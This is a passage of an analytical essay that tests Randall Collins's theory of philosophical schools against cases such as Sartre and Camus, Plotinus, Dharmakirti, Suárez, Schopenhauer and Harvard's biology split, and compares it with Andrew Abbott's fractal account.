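The closest neighbour is often a teacher. Collins argues that pupils of famous teachers have the most to gain from a break because they are in the most danger of seeming unoriginal. Readers already know the teacher's ideas, so a pupil who repeats them adds nothing new. The pupil of an obscure teacher can safely repeat the teacher's ideas and would gain little by attacking them. Famous teachers also pass on confidence, ambition and a sense of which questions will soon matter, all of which a pupil can use to challenge the teacher's doctrine.

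Collins's rebels are insiders, not the young outsiders of the more familiar picture. They have direct links to the leading thinkers of the previous generation, and they rebel against their own teachers or their own original group. Lundberg contrasts this account with that of the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who sees philosophical revolts as attacks on a prevailing orthodoxy.

Many pupils never rebel. Collins says those who see early that they won't win a place of their own often choose to apply the master's ideas to a special subject or to explain them to others. A scholar can have a good career as an expert on Michel Foucault without trying to be the next Foucault. The rebels don't stay angry for ever, either. Friedrich Engels, as an elder statesman of Marxism, gave the Idealists generous credit for preparing the way.

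Sometimes the teacher's death makes a break unnecessary. George Herbert Mead died in the 1930s partway through a lecture course at the University of Chicago, and his young teaching assistant Herbert Blumer finished it. Blumer named Mead's ideas "symbolic interactionism", defended them against rival schools and turned them into a research programme. This was the school that later resented Garfinkel's followers so much. Blumer made large contributions of his own but presented them as Mead's. Collins thinks this worked because Mead was little known outside a circle of local disciples, so Blumer could become eminent without competing with him.

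Counting rebellions is not enough to test the claim about famous teachers, because famous teachers have more pupils. In Collins's Greek charts, the dominant philosophers have ten times as many links to disciples as the minor ones, so they would face ten times as many rebellions even if every pupil were equally likely to rebel. A historian would have to compare the proportion of each teacher's pupils who broke away. The records also favour famous teachers, since few people wrote about rebellions against unknown ones.

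### Ambition, conviction and the quarrel over Communism

Collins says that Sartre, Merleau-Ponty and Camus argued only "ostensibly" about politics. He thinks the underlying cause was that each needed to differ from the others to have a separate reputation and something new to say. In *The Sociology of Philosophies* he even calls the break between Camus and Sartre fated.

A fellow sociologist who reviewed the book in 1999 cited this passage in arguing more generally that Collins promises to show what motivates intellectuals but then reduces their motives to the pursuit of attention. Most writers do want recognition, but they want other things as well. Machiavelli wrote his *Discourses* out of despair at the condition of Italy, which is consistent with his wanting readers. An idea can also excite the person who has it because it is beautiful or apt, before anyone else has heard of it. On this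 objection, Collins must either admit the full range of motives and say how they shaped the work, or keep to the motives that lead to fame and explain reputations but not creativity.

The New York Review of Books adds that philosophy is an odd career for someone who mainly wants recognition, since many great philosophers could have had more fame and money in other work that suited them well. Collins could answer that they wanted the attention of other philosophers, which no other career offers, but the only evidence that they wanted it is that they became philosophers. Gilbert has a similar complaint about emotional energy, which he calls a kind of black box that switches on whenever two philosophers meet.

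The political explanation has a lot in its favour for Camus and Sartre. Aronson describes how both men tried to keep an independent left alive between the Communists and their opponents, and how the Cold War, and then the Korean War, made that position impossible to hold. Sartre moved towards the Communists and Camus against them. Neither had to invent a disagreement, because people across the French left faced the same choice. Camus had also lost a friend over politics before. In a 1944 interview that *Camus and Sartre* quotes, he named André Malraux as one of his three friends in the literary world, but said he no longer saw him because of his political positions.

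Some evidence also supports Collins's explanation. *Camus and Sartre* (2018) counts at least five interviews and articles between 1944 and 1946 in which Camus publicly separated himself from existentialism and from Sartre, though their friendship was at its height and the break was still six years away. Camus seems to have been especially sensitive about being seen as Sartre's follower, as Collins would expect of the less famous of the two. But Sartre also insisted at least twice in those years that they differed, both politically and philosophically. Aronson agrees that the two men defined themselves against each other but rejects the idea that their friendship had to end.

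In 1956, with the worst of the Cold War over, Sartre met Merleau-Ponty again at a conference in Venice, realised how much they still had in common, and slowly began to rebuild the friendship. This suggests that politics had done much to separate them. Sartre and Camus both condemned the Soviet invasion of Hungary that year, but they never made up. Collins might say that they were still competing. Aronson explains it more simply, saying that Camus could not forgive the personal attack and that the war in Algeria had given them something new to disagree about.

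Collins answers the charge that he makes intellectuals into cynics in his 2002 article, where he says that someone who attacks a more successful rival in the name of truth should not be judged insincere. Serious intellectuals believe their own ideas are true, and the more committed they are, the harder they find it to separate the merit of those ideas from the recognition they feel they deserve. A small difference between friends therefore grows both because each sincerely believes in their own position and because each has a career that depends on it.

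This is plausible, and it removes the charge of cynicism. It doesn't justify the word "ostensibly", which still implies that competition was the real cause and politics only the apparent one. Collins could also make the weaker claim that limited attention determines which disagreements become schools, whatever the motives behind them. Histories of philosophy would then be full of dramatic breaks even if nobody had ever wanted attention.

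### What could tell the two accounts apart

If conviction is the main reason pupils break away, those who disagree with their teachers to the same degree should leave at about the same rate whether the field is crowded or sparse. If competition is the main reason, they should leave more often when places are open. To test this, historians would need a measure of disagreement that doesn't depend on the break itself, such as a comparison of what teacher and pupil had published before it.

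Teachers' early deaths offer another test, because they are mostly unrelated to doctrine. On Collins's account, pupils whose teachers die young should stay loyal more often than pupils whose teachers live on and keep their place in the field. Blumer is one case, but a few dozen would be much stronger evidence. If pupils broke away only out of conviction, the two groups should differ little. A dead teacher also can't provoke anybody by replying, so historians would have to allow for that.

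Another test is whether people with no reputation to protect, such as ordinary readers and party members, divided over Communism along the same lines as Sartre and Camus. If they did, ambition can't explain why the split fell along those lines, though it might still explain why two such famous writers fought over it so publicly.

Private papers, whose absence from Collins's book Lundberg regretted, are probably the best source for telling conviction from competition, and the Idealists wrote to one another constantly. A philosopher moved by conviction should express doubts in private before he has anything to gain from them, while one moved by competition should begin to find faults in his friend's system at about the time reviewers start calling him a disciple.

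## How weakened schools merge

A *merger* joins schools that used to be separate. Collins's rule that weak positions combine implies four steps.

Support first moves to an outside rival, such as a new religion with its own patrons or a new kind of college. The old schools all lose income, whatever they teach. Their philosophers then gain less from refuting one another, because much of the audience that cared who won has left.

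At this point, two neighbouring schools that are losing pupils to the same outsider start to gain from an alliance, however bitterly they fought before. They already read the same books, and together they may have enough students to fill a classroom. Finally, a thinker or an organisation combines their positions. Collins says this often produces one last burst of brilliant work, when a synthesis brings the old ideas together into "a defensive position against the alien thinkers of the new intellectual base".

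If this is right, the loss of support should come before the synthesis. That can be checked against dates.

### Synthesis, syncretism and alliance

Mergers differ in how much they change the doctrines involved. A *synthesis* reworks doctrines into a new system and gives up some of their original claims. In twelfth-century China, Zhu Xi gave Confucian ethics a theory of the universe, in which an underlying principle shapes the material of each thing. This theory answered questions that Buddhists had raised and Confucians had mostly ignored. Zhu Xi continued to attack Buddhism, and a Buddhist could not have accepted his system without abandoning Buddhism.

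*Syncretism* places the parts side by side or declares them equivalent. Chinese thinkers did this with Confucianism, Buddhism and Daoism under the slogan "unity of the three doctrines". The emperor Xiaozong, a contemporary of Zhu Xi, recommended Buddhism for the mind, Daoism for the body and Confucianism for governing the world. Nobody had to give up a doctrine, because each had a separate use. Four centuries later Lin Zhao'en, who had given up on the civil-service examinations, founded a movement that taught all three as one. It still has temples in Fujian.

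The three traditions kept separate bases throughout. Confucians had the examinations and the offices they led to, while monks and Daoist priests had monasteries and temples. The slogan was probably most useful to the Buddhists and Daoists, who needed officials to tolerate them. It eased relations among the schools without reducing their number.

An *alliance* is cooperation between schools that keep their separate doctrines. In 155 BC Athens sent three philosophers to persuade the Roman Senate to reduce the city's fine of 500 talents for plundering the town of Oropus. They were Carneades of the Academy, Diogenes of the Stoa and Critolaus of the Lyceum. The Senate cut the fine to 100 talents. Carneades had made his name by attacking Stoic arguments, and the embassy did nothing to settle that dispute. An alliance needs only a shared interest, so it can form much faster than a synthesis and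 end as soon as its goal is met.

### Plotinus and the pagan schools

Plotinus (about 205 to 270) studied in Alexandria and opened a school in Rome when he was forty. Historians call him the founder of Neoplatonism, although he and his followers called themselves Platonists. In the *Life of Plotinus*, his pupil and editor Porphyry describes classes that used readings from commentators on both Plato and Aristotle. Porphyry says that Stoic and Aristotelian doctrines are embedded in Plotinus's writings, which condense nearly all of Aristotle's *Metaphysics*.

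The One is at the top of Plotinus's universe and is too simple to describe. It produces Intellect, Intellect produces Soul, and Soul produces the physical world. Each does this without planning it or losing anything, as fire gives off heat. Intellect resembles Aristotle's god, a mind that thinks about itself, and its thoughts are Plato's Forms, the perfect patterns of things. Plato and Aristotle had disagreed about whether such objects of thought are more fundamental than physical things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Neoplatonism*, the Neoplatonists regarded this disagreement as an unimportant detail, which fits the second step's requirement that an old dispute lose its value.

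The Neoplatonists also took over much of Stoic ethics, but they rejected the Stoic view that everything real is a body, and they rejected Epicureanism almost entirely. Porphyry may have been a little more generous to Epicureanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Porphyry* (2005) describes a reading of his letter to his wife Marcella in which the rival schools' ethics become stages of a single progression. On this reading, Aristotle's moderate emotions suit a good citizen, Epicurus's advice on self-sufficiency helps someone who is starting to purify the soul, and Platonism leads to the highest stage.

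Collins sees Plotinus's synthesis as the last burst of creativity from a declining pagan philosophy, with Christianity as the rising rival. The dates don't fit this well, since Constantine began to favour the Church in 312 and 313, more than forty years after Plotinus died. Plotinus was also well connected. Senators attended his classes, and the emperor Gallienus and his wife admired him so much that he asked them to rebuild a ruined city where he and his friends could live under Plato's laws. Porphyry blames jealous courtiers for the plan's failure.

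Plotinus did argue with Christians, including Gnostics, who claimed secret revelations and said that Plato had not reached the depths of intellectual reality. He often attacked the Gnostics in class and wrote a treatise against them, and his colleague Amelius wrote forty more against a single Gnostic book. But the dispute was over who understood Plato's subject better, and nothing in Porphyry's account suggests that the Gnostics were taking the school's money or pupils. Porphyry later wrote a large work against Christianity in general, sometime after 270. As late as 303 the Roman state was on the pagan side, and the emperor Diocletian was persecuting Christians.

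The idea of uniting the schools was also much older than any Christian threat. *The Question of "Eclecticism"* (Dillon and Long 1988) describes how Antiochus of Ascalon left the Academy in 87 BC and declared that Plato, Aristotle and the Stoics agreed on most points. He treated their differences as largely verbal, though he dropped the Stoic claim that health and wealth make no difference to happiness. His opponents were the sceptics who then ran the Academy. Antiochus therefore made peace with distant schools to oppose his own colleagues, which is nearly the reverse of Collins's third step.

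Collins could answer that the schools of Athens were in serious trouble at the time. War with Rome reached the city in 87 BC, and the Academy's line of heads ended within a few years. But another former Academic, Aenesidemus, responded to the same quarrel by founding a new sceptical school. Dillon and Long describe eclecticism and scepticism as alternative remedies for the same problem, a philosophical inheritance that had become too varied. If they are right, the same condition can lead one thinker to combine the schools and another to reject them all.

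Outsiders could not simply order a merger either. In 69 BC the Roman proconsul Lucius Gellius called the philosophers of Athens together and urged them to settle their controversies. More than three centuries later, people still counted Platonists, Stoics and Aristotelians separately.

The best evidence for Collins is a count by the critic Longinus, Porphyry's former teacher. In a preface written in the 260s, which Porphyry quotes at length, Longinus says that there were many philosophers in his youth but that they are now strangely scarce. He names twenty from his lifetime: nine Platonists, eight Stoics and three Aristotelians. If each philosopher counts equally, the effective number of schools is 2.6. Longinus names no Epicureans, and he thinks only Plotinus and Amelius are worth studying.

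Pagan philosophy as a whole seems to have been short of teachers before Plotinus died. The list is one man's opinion, and older people often complain that there used to be more talent, but Aristotelians also stopped producing important commentaries on Aristotle after about 200, and Platonists took over the work. Plotinus's synthesis may well have been easier to accept because so few Stoics and Aristotelians were left to object.

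### Dharmakirti and late Indian Buddhism

Collins counts Dharmakirti's philosophy among the "last gasps" of Buddhism in India as its monastic universities declined. Dharmakirti built on Dignaga, an earlier Buddhist logician who recognised only two sources of knowledge, perception and inference. Dharmakirti developed this view into a full theory of evidence and linked it to the Buddhist doctrine that everything real is momentary. He held that a thing is real only if it can produce effects.

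Dharmakirti also drew on two Buddhist schools that disagreed about the physical world. The Sautrantikas held that objects exist outside the mind, and he assumed this in much of his reasoning. The Yogacarins held that objects are appearances within the mind, and he sided with them when he took the analysis further. A Buddhist of either school could therefore use most of his logic.

That logic was useful against outsiders. Jackson's *Atheology and Buddhalogy in Dharmakirti's Pramanavarttika* studies how Dharmakirti's main work combines arguments for atheism with an account of the highest good. Buddhists had a standing dispute with some Hindu schools over whether a creator God exists. In this respect the work does resemble a common front.

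Dharmakirti's dates are uncertain. The historian Erich Frauwallner placed his life at about 600 to 660, using the reports of two Chinese pilgrims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Dharmakīrti* explains that Xuanzang, who was in India from 629 to 645, left Dharmakirti out of his list of famous philosophers, while Yijing, who was there from 675 to 685, mentioned him. Xuanzang's omission is inconclusive, according to the encyclopedia, because Dharmakirti seems to have become famous only after some delay. Helmut Krasser has argued for the middle of the sixth century. The Austrian Academy of Sciences' database entry, *Dharmakīrti (550-650)*, gives a range that overlaps both estimates.

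None of these dates supports Collins's account. Himal Southasian's *The demise of Buddhist philosophy in Southasia* puts the decay of Buddhism in India at around the thirteenth century, and the great monastery of Nalanda fell in about 1200. Even on Frauwallner's late dating of Dharmakirti, that was more than five hundred years after he lived, or about sixteen of Collins's generations. Buddhist institutions also grew during that time. The Pala kings of Bengal founded another great monastic university, Vikramashila, in about 800.

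The strongest point in favour of Collins's timing, though a limited one, is that the decline was uneven. Xuanzang found thousands of monks at Nalanda but passed many deserted monasteries elsewhere, especially in the north-west. A Buddhist philosopher at the time could have known that his religion was losing ground in parts of India. To show that these losses led to the synthesis, a historian would need evidence that they affected the places where Dharmakirti studied and taught.

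The eighth-century Buddhist Shantarakshita is a better example of someone who merged rival schools. He combined Yogacara and Dharmakirti's logic with Madhyamaka, whose followers denied that anything exists independently. He then helped to establish Buddhism in Tibet, where scholars kept using Dharmakirti's works long after the Indian monasteries had disappeared. But Tibet offered a new royal patron, so his career also fits a period when support for Buddhism was expanding.

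### Suárez and scholasticism

Collins's third great synthesiser, Francisco Suárez (1548 to 1617), was a Spanish Jesuit. His *Metaphysical Disputations* came out in 1597, when the Thomists, the Scotists and the nominalists had been arguing for over two centuries. De Wulf, in *History of Medieval Philosophy*, calls him the most eclectic of the Spanish scholastics and says he took much of his material from Thomism but disagreed with it on important questions.

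One of these questions was the relation between what a thing is and the fact that it exists. Thomists held that the two are really distinct in everything except God, while Suárez held that only the mind separates them. He agreed with the Scotists that a single concept of being covers both God and creatures, but he kept the Thomist view that the word "being" applies to them by analogy. He came closest to the nominalists in saying that each thing is individual simply by being the thing it is. His work was a real synthesis because he gave reasons for every choice and organized the results into one treatise.

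When Suárez published his *Metaphysical Disputations* in 1597, scholasticism already faced threats from outside. Humanists had mocked its logic for generations, and the Reformation had taken many universities out of the Catholic Church's control. The usual candidate for the outside rival is the new philosophy of the seventeenth century, but Suárez can't have been defending scholasticism against René Descartes, who was one year old in 1597 and published nothing until 1637.

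However, Suárez's base was growing. Philosophy was flourishing in Spain and Portugal, the Jesuits had opened colleges across Catholic Europe, and there were new universities in Mexico and Peru. Protestant professors in northern Europe read the Spanish scholastics too. The old enemies had not united either. Jesuit and Dominican theologians were fighting so bitterly over grace and free will that a papal commission spent nearly ten years on the dispute. The pope ended it in 1607 without choosing a winner.

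The outcome looks more like Collins's account of growing schools. *Latin American Colonial Scholasticism* (Pich 2023) lists Thomism, Scotism and Suarezianism as separate traditions in the colonial universities. Suárez had combined the positions of the older schools, and his followers became another school alongside them. A synthesis reduces the number of schools only if the pupils of the schools it combines adopt it.

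### What can be saved of the timing

The outside rival had not yet captured the base in any of the three cases. A defender of Collins could drop that part of the claim and say only that schools combine when they lose support, whatever the reason. Plotinus would then fit fairly well. The third century brought civil wars and invasions, raiders sacked Athens in 267, and Longinus noticed the shortage of philosophers at about the same time. Dharmakirti would remain a doubtful case, and Suárez still wouldn't fit.

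Another defence is that outside pressure determines which syntheses people adopt, even if it has little to do with why anyone writes them. Plotinus may not have intended to save paganism, but his system was available when later pagans needed one. The emperor Julian, who tried to restore the old religion in the 360s, was a devoted Neoplatonist, and pagan Neoplatonists taught in Athens until the sixth century.

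This version is the most plausible, but its claim is weaker than Collins's, and the rival can also adopt the synthesis. Augustine knew the works of Plotinus and Porphyry closely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most students in Alexandria's philosophy classes were Christians by the end of the fifth century, and Neoplatonism may even have helped educated people accept Christianity.

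Any version of the rule that weak positions combine must also account for syntheses made when schools were thriving. Collins names Aristotle and Zhu Xi as great synthesisers, but Aristotle worked while the Athenian schools were being founded, and Zhu Xi's movement was on its way to controlling the Chinese examinations. Dying traditions also produce many commentators who combine nothing. To test the rule, a historian would have to list the major syntheses in a tradition, record whether posts and pupils had been increasing or decreasing over the previous generation, and see whether syntheses were more frequent after a decrease. Three famous examples can't show this, especially if Collins noticed them because they seemed to come near the end of a tradition.

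### Whether one author can merge schools

A school in Collins's sense recruits successors, so two schools have merged only when they recruit successors together. A book can combine two schools' doctrines while their supporters carry on separately, as the Thomists and Scotists did after Suárez combined theirs.

Plotinus wanted to work out what Plato meant and to defend him against unfair critics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He did not think of himself as uniting schools. His collected writings, the *Enneads*, contain many refutations of the Aristotelians and Stoics whose ideas he used, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plotinus (204—270 C.E.)*. Some Greek contemporaries accused him of copying Numenius, an earlier Platonist, so they too saw him as a member of one school. There is no record of the Stoics or Aristotelians joining him as a group.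 Both schools seem to have run out of teachers, and the Platonists kept the parts of their work that they could use. Only the Platonists were still recruiting, so *absorption* describes this better than *merger*.

Plotinus's own school was no more durable as an organisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no evidence that it survived him, and nearly all the main members of his circle left Rome around the time of Gallienus's murder in 268. The later Neoplatonist schools in Athens and Alexandria had separate origins, but they inherited a set of books and a way of reading Plato from him.

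Dharmakirti's teacher and pupils belonged to a single lineage of Buddhist logicians. His work may have given Sautrantikas and Yogacarins a common method, but this would count as a merger only if the two schools also began to train students together.

Porphyry's conversion shows what joining a school involved for one person. He arrived in Rome from Longinus's school believing that the Forms exist outside Intellect, and he wrote a paper against Plotinus. Amelius replied, Porphyry answered him, and Amelius replied again. Porphyry then changed his mind and read a public recantation to the class. Longinus thought Porphyry was mistaken and wrote against his new view. Porphyry was already a Platonist, so his conversion does not show two schools merging, but similar conversions by a few dozen Stoics would be good reason to speak of a merger.

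## What else happens to surplus schools

The Stoics and Aristotelians of Plotinus's time seem to have run out of teachers without joining anyone. Collins describes this as the usual fate of a surplus school, and links mergers to the loss of jobs and money. The New York Review of Books summarises the theory as saying that groups of philosophers last until other groups absorb or extinguish them. Even a loss of support need not lead to a merger. *Attribution Bias in Philosophical Knowledge Graphs* (2026) restates the theory, saying that shifts in the material base give some networks a chance to grow while others have to dissolve.

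Greece had several schools besides the four that lasted. Phaedo, a pupil of Socrates, founded one at Elis. Menedemus later moved it to Eretria, and it ended after Menedemus died in the third century BC. The Cyrenaics, who lasted about a century, taught that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, and they valued momentary bodily pleasures most. Epicurus also made pleasure the highest good but gave more weight to freedom from pain, and his school replaced theirs. Collins could say that these two neighbouring schools had competed for one place. Too little of the Elis school's doctrine survives to tell which rival, if any, took its pupils.

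### Exclusion

Some thinkers fail before they have a school. Collins says that well-connected people often produce more good ideas than a field has room for. His main example is Arthur Schopenhauer, who had studied under Fichte and had sponsors in Goethe's circle, so Collins considers his high hopes realistic. Schopenhauer published *The World as Will and Representation* at the end of 1818. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *Schopenhauer’s devoted disciples*, it received almost no attention, and the few notices were mostly hostile.

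He then applied to teach at Berlin. Hübscher (1958), in *Schopenhauer als Hochschullehrer*, describes the trial lecture on the four kinds of cause that Schopenhauer gave to the philosophy faculty on 23 March 1820. In the discussion, Hegel insisted that "animal functions" referred to unconscious processes in the body, not conscious movements. Schopenhauer cited the physiologist Albrecht von Haller against him, and a Professor Lichtenstein sided with Schopenhauer.

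When Schopenhauer got permission to teach, he asked the registrar to schedule his lectures at the same hour as Hegel's. Dienstag reports in *Schopenhauer vs Hegel* that hundreds of students went to Hegel's lectures and five registered for Schopenhauer's. Nobody registered the following semester, so the course did not run.

Schopenhauer might have had a respectable audience at another time of day, which is an obvious alternative to Collins's explanation that other Idealists had taken all the places. But the choice of hour can't explain why readers had already ignored his book.

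*Ornithorhynchus Paradoxus*, a study of Schopenhauer's reception between 1818 and 1848, partly supports Collins's claim that readers saw only another version of Fichte. Some readers did treat him as an Idealist and found him unoriginal, missing what was distinctive about him, as Collins would expect. But academics also thought that his work went against the spirit of the age, because it made reason subordinate to the will. They had noticed his view of reason and disliked it, which has little to do with a lack of places.

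The study also finds that his first followers appeared in this period, before the 1850s, when Collins says new places opened. These few followers were not a school, but they show that he could recruit while the field was supposedly full. Collins calls him lucky to have lived long enough for a later generation to discover him. His prominent followers then included Richard Wagner and Friedrich Nietzsche. Collins says most people in his position remain secondary figures known only to specialists.

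Collins thinks these years of frustration formed Schopenhauer's bitter personality. He expects the people who aimed highest, and who held out longest without recognition, to attack their successful rivals most fiercely. The dates complicate this. Schopenhauer clashed with Hegel before students stayed away from his lectures, though the failure of his book may already have soured him. Collins suggests testing the idea by comparing biographies, but admits that scholars rarely write biographies of the unsuccessful.

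### Becoming a follower

Few people can wait thirty years for a place. Collins says that intellectuals reach a turning point, usually as they enter mid-career, when they have to decide whether they can still compete for one. Those who give up often become specialists in someone else's ideas or commentators on them. He says commentators do especially well if they are the first to import ideas from another country or discipline, because they can offer local readers something new without inventing a doctrine.

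Julius Frauenstädt began as a Hegelian, met Schopenhauer in the winter of 1846–47, and became his main editor and literary executor. Kai Froeb says in a short profile on hegel.net that several people made the same switch once Schopenhauer's fame began to rise in the 1850s. Frauenstädt is now known for his work for Schopenhauer.

Such moves change the size of schools without combining their doctrines. If enough members leave one by one, a school can disappear even though they are all still teaching.

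Arguments can also turn independent thinkers into followers. Collins notes that a critic who wants to belittle a rival often says that somebody better known has already made the same point, which concedes that the better-known person's work has value. Collins thinks people make many such concessions because they need allies against their rivals, and that these concessions reduce a potentially endless number of disagreements to a few well-known schools.

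### Founding a separate specialty

A group that is losing one competition can start another with its own audience, journals and posts. Collins says that conflict with molecular biologists produced ecology. Edward O. Wilson, an entomologist in Harvard's biology department, describes that conflict in his memoir *Naturalist* (1994). Over one long stretch, the molecular biologists won seven of eight professorial appointments. When Wilson proposed a joint appointment for an ecologist named Smith, James Watson replied, "Anyone who would hire an ecologist is out of his mind." Harvard Magazine's *James Watson and Edward O. Wilson* reports that Watson also called professors of classification and anatomy "stamp collectors".

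Wilson's account differs from Collins's on what the field biologists founded. After the meeting about Smith, a senior colleague warned Wilson that "ecology" had become a dirty word, and the group largely avoided it for most of the next decade. They called their subject evolutionary biology, a name Wilson believes he thought up for a course in 1958. Ecology also already existed as a subject. In January 1960, a publisher asked Wilson to review the manuscript of a short textbook on animal populations by Larry Slobodkin, who had trained under the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson at Yale.

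The Harvard group's main creation was an organisation. Its members began to meet separately, became a Committee on Macrobiology by autumn 1960, and had a formal Committee on Evolutionary Biology two years later. According to *The Genome*, the struggle ended only when Harvard's biologists agreed to split the department in two. Smith became a member after the molecular biologists left to form their own department.

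The field biologists could hold out because they had separate funding. Most of the senior ones were curators or professors in Harvard's museums, plant collections and research forest, where old endowments continued to support them. A group with its own questions but no separate funding would probably have lost its posts as its members retired.

The Harvard case also includes something close to a merger. The committee brought together specialists in different groups of organisms whose interests, Wilson says, were sharply divided. They organised while a well-funded rival was taking the appointments they needed. This fits Collins's account of weakened schools joining forces better than the cases of Plotinus, Dharmakirti or Suárez do, and Collins calls the response a "counter-synthesis".

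The two kinds of biology later moved closer together. At a public discussion in 2009, Wilson said that evolutionary biologists had taken up molecular methods, that molecular biologists had begun to study evolution, and that Watson had been right about the need for molecular biology to grow (Harvard Gazette, 2009). *Structural Power and Epistemologies in the Scientific Field*, however, finds social and institutional barriers to a wider reconciliation between biologists who study how living things work and those who study why they evolved. Separate careers may therefore keep two specialties apart even when their members use many of the same methods.

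### Stalemate between well-funded schools

Collins's "intellectual fortresses", the four Hellenistic schools and the three late medieval ones, disagreed for centuries. They show that a well-funded school need not give way. But neither field had more than six schools, so these cases don't show whether money can sustain surplus schools.

Collins explains their persistence with the philosopher W. V. Quine's point that people can adjust a system of ideas in many places without giving up its framework. For example, when sceptics in the Academy attacked the Stoic account of certain knowledge, Stoics kept the account and added conditions to their definition. He also says that mutual insults became part of the Hellenistic schools' identities.

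*The Fifteenth-Century Shift* (2010), a blog post, quotes the historian Zenon Kaluza, who says that from about 1400 philosophers stopped taking responsibility for positions of their own. He says nearly every philosopher of the century was a follower, fighting on behalf of Thomas Aquinas, Albert the Great, Duns Scotus, Giles of Rome or John Buridan, and that universities passed statutes to remove undesirables.

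Kaluza's list has five masters, while Collins counts three schools. Albert had taught Aquinas, and the two agreed on most major questions, yet Thomists and Albertists formed opposing groups. A historian could count them as one school by doctrine or two by organisation.

India is a better test of whether money can sustain surplus schools. Its six orthodox Hindu schools alone reach Collins's maximum, and Jain philosophers also argued with them. Collins says these schools had strong material bases, maintained stable alliances and splits, and answered criticism by making their differences more extreme. The field seems to have stayed crowded. However, Indian tradition pairs the six schools, such as Nyaya with Vaisheshika, so a historian who treated each pair as one position would count only three.

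Collins thinks stalemates end when the material base changes, regardless of what the rivals say about each other. In Europe, royal and noble courts began to support thinkers outside the universities, and new networks carried intellectual news among them. Humanists, and later the leaders of the scientific revolution, made all the scholastic schools look out of date at once. The word "dunce" comes from the name of Duns Scotus, a scholastic whose admirers had called him the "subtle doctor".

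Fast-moving sciences may escape this pattern because scientists settle old disputes and compete over new results. *Science is a Small-Numbers Operation, After All* (2007), a blog post on Collins's theory, describes science as a very large number of small contests in which a few groups compete to solve a problem and then move on to another. Mathematical notation and laboratory equipment speed up their discoveries. Nobody has to train successors to defend an answer that everyone has accepted. Collins says scientists therefore quarrel over who made a discovery first, which philosophers seldom do because they agree less on what counts as a contribution. The exception probably applies only where evidence can settle the question. Harvard's biologists were also arguing about which subjects deserved professorships, which no experiment could decide.

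### What a change in numbers can show

Suppose a field has eight schools in one generation and four in the next. Each of the following could have happened, and a historian would need different evidence for each.

| What happened | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| Schools merged | Their pupils train together, under teachers who draw on both traditions. |
| Schools died out | They stop attracting pupils, and no other school adopts their doctrines. |
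| Members became followers elsewhere | Named people move to the surviving schools and teach those schools' doctrines. |
| Members founded a specialty | They keep their posts and pupils, but they and the old field stop replying to each other. |

The fall from eight schools to four doesn't show which of these explanations is right, and several could be true at once. Exclusion is harder to detect, because someone like Schopenhauer in 1820 had no school to include in the first count. A historian would have to look for such people in lecture lists and publishers' catalogues.

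Counting specialties can make it look as if schools have split when none has. Suppose two of a field's six schools leave to start a specialty, and a newcomer founds a third school there. The number of specialties has doubled and the number of schools has risen from six to seven, although every original school is intact. Harvard's biology department split in two in a similar way, but its molecular and field biologists had never been a single school. To show that a school split within one attention space, a historian would need evidence that the two groups once recruited pupils to a shared position and kept answering each other after they separated.

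## Other theories of why schools split and merge

Suárez combined the positions of several scholastic schools, and his followers then became one more school. This is an awkward case for Collins's theory, but it fits a pattern that the philosopher and historian of science Thomas Kuhn described in *The Road Since Structure* (1990). Kuhn says that when two scientific fields seem to unite, the result is usually a third field. Two other lines of research, on how arguments repeat themselves and how organisations compete, also overlap heavily with Collins's work and sometimes lead to opposite predictions.

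### The same argument inside each camp

Social scientists have argued for generations about whether to measure society or interpret it. In *Chaos of Disciplines* (2001), the sociologist Andrew Abbott claims that the people on each side then have the same argument among themselves. He calls such oppositions fractal, after shapes whose parts resemble the whole.

*Después de Chaos* (Abbott 2016), a later summary of the theory, sorts research methods this way. Some quantitative researchers build causal models, while others use numbers mainly to describe, for example by grouping similar cases. Some qualitative researchers code cultural material to count it, while others interpret what they see in the field. A researcher who groups cases is therefore quantitative compared with an ethnographer but qualitative compared with a causal modeller.

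The theory also explains how positions change over time. Two sides, A and B, separate and fight. B loses, but its subject matter remains, so some of the winners have to take it up. A then divides into an A version and a B version, and both groups still think of themselves as A.

Suppose quantitative sociologists win such a fight, and most of their colleagues now work with surveys. Someone still has to ask what the respondents thought the questions meant, which used to be the qualitative side's subject. Some of the winners take this up while others keep refining their causal models. Soon the two groups are arguing about measurement and interpretation, although both call themselves quantitative. If the interpreters win this second fight, they also take over the counting, and they can then split over how much of it to do.

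Abbott's main historical example differs slightly because the second opponent came from outside the field. In American sociology in the 1970s, conflict theorists, who explained society by struggles between groups, defeated consensus theorists, who explained it by shared norms. The conflict theorists had found it easy to dismiss institutions as a product of their opponents' unthinking belief in stability. Once they had won, they had to explain stability themselves. They also faced economists who thought institutions were an illusion produced by individuals acting in markets, and in arguing against them they ended up defending much of what they had just attacked.

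Collins and Abbott agree that winning schools split, but only Abbott predicts what they will split over. In Collins's theory, a pupil can deny any central part of the doctrine, as long as somebody replies. Abbott expects the old dispute to return within the winning school. The German Idealists partly fit his theory. Schelling's philosophy of nature restored some of the independence that Fichte had denied to the world outside the mind. Hegel's break with Schelling is harder to explain as a return of the same dispute, since both men believed in a single absolute.

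Collins and Abbott disagree more sharply about money. Collins expects growing support to produce rival schools and shrinking support to produce mergers. Abbott argues that new resources let a field divide without a fight, as biology divided into ecology, genetics, microbiology and other specialties whose members are all still biologists. He expects the old opposition to recur when resources are too scarce for such a division. When universities stop expanding, advancing in an academic career becomes harder, so young scholars need to offer something new, and many turn to the side that lost the previous dispute.

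Abbott's and Collins's theories could both be right, but about different degrees of hardship. Scholars can still compete for posts at a university with a hiring freeze, but not at a closed monastery. If schools tended to split during hiring freezes and merge during closures, Abbott's theory would explain the splits and Collins's the mergers.

Abbott gives no separate account of mergers, but he describes something like absorption. Winners who take over the losers' subjects tend to drift towards an eclectic middle position. Plotinus's Platonists fit this well. Other groups choose the more extreme side at every division and break up into tiny sects, as Abbott says American academic Marxists did.

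The theory also explains how the symbolic interactionists could call the ethnomethodologists' claims both absurd and unoriginal. Abbott points out that anyone can present an opponent's position as a variant of their own by going back to a shared ancestor, or make it look distant by concentrating on the latest disagreement.

This flexibility makes the theory hard to test. When a sociologist claims to be a positivist, listeners learn little until they know who the comparison is with. A historian looking back at a quarrel can probably find several old oppositions in it. A fair test would first record which opposition separated the winners from the losers in the earlier dispute, then ask readers who don't know the theory to classify the next split.

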